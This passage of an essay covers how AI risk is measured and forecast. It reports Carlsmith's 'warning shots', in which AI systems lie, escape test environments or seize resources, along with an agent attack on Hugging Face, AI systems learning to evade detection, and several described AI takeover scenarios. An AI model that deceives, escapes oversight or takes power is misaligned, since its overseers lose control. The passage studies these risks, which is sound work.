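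An incident can also serve as a warning even if nobody has measured the AI system's power. Carlsmith uses the term *warning shots* for early cases in which fairly weak AI systems lie to people, escape from test environments or get access to resources without permission. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of AI agents looks much like a warning shot. But Carlsmith expects fewer of them as systems get better at predicting what people will detect. A fall in incidents could therefore mean that AI systems have become safer, or that they have become better at avoiding detection.

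Precise measurements don't guarantee a response either. Carlsmith compares AI with climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and governments began to discuss it at a high level in the late 1960s. Researchers have measured carbon dioxide in the air accurately for decades, so a lack of numbers can't be the main reason the problem is getting worse.

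### A dispute about what counts as a catastrophe

Forecasters need the most precision, because someone must eventually be able to judge whether a forecast came true. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups that disagreed about the risk from AI, to find out why they disagreed. The "concerned" group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mainly forecasters with strong records on other questions, put it at 0.12%.

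The institute had wanted a definition closer to "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", but struggled to find a satisfactory way to decide whether that had happened. It settled on human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which meant that one of these had to begin before 2100 and last for at least a million years:

- world GDP below $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars;
- a human population below 1 million.

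These conditions are precise, apart from the difficulty of waiting a million years to check them. But one reader of the results thought they covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expected from AI takeovers. An economy run by AI systems might grow enormously, and the systems might keep many people alive. He described several takeovers that wouldn't count:

- AI systems kill billions of people, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources or less.
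- They gain control of a powerful country, take part in the economy and in diplomacy, and quickly extend their influence.
- They obtain legal rights, compete peacefully and end up owning nearly everything.

He acknowledged that people might disagree about how bad the last two are, since everyone alive at the time might live well. He still counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose control of its long-term future.

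Two people who expect the same events can report very different probabilities if they use different definitions. If two forecasters both see a 40% chance of an AI takeover, and only a quarter of takeovers meet the institute's definition, one could count every takeover and report 40%, while the other could use the institute's definition and report 10%. Averaging their answers would give 25%, which neither of them believes under either definition.

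However, the choice of definition doesn't fully explain the gap between the groups. The institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100.

| Event before 2100 | Concerned group | Sceptics | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI | 20% | 0.12% | About 170 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years | 32% | 1% | 32 |

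The sceptics considered mass death about eight times as likely as the narrower catastrophe, while the concerned group considered it only 1.6 times as likely. The ratio between the groups' estimates is much smaller for mass death, but at 32-fold it is still too large to be just a misunderstanding about words.

Part of the disagreement may concern timing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone who expects a catastrophe in 2300 and someone who expects none at all would both give a low probability of one by 2100. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right, although his main arguments don't depend on the date.

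Participants in the project also answered a question closer to power: when would AI displace humans as the primary force that determines what happens in the future? The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The same reader pointed out that "displace" might include a world where people follow the advice of AI systems that faithfully represent their interests, or where people gradually merge with AI. The institute agreed that the question was highly imperfect and invited better ones.

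He suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. This question would cover peaceful takeovers, because it concerns power that the systems hold even if they never use it. For the same reason, the answer would be hard to check if the systems didn't want to harm anyone. He also suggested asking when civilisation would use more than a hundredth of the sun's energy output in a year. That would be much easier to check, but the answer wouldn't show whether people or AI systems had decided how to use the energy.
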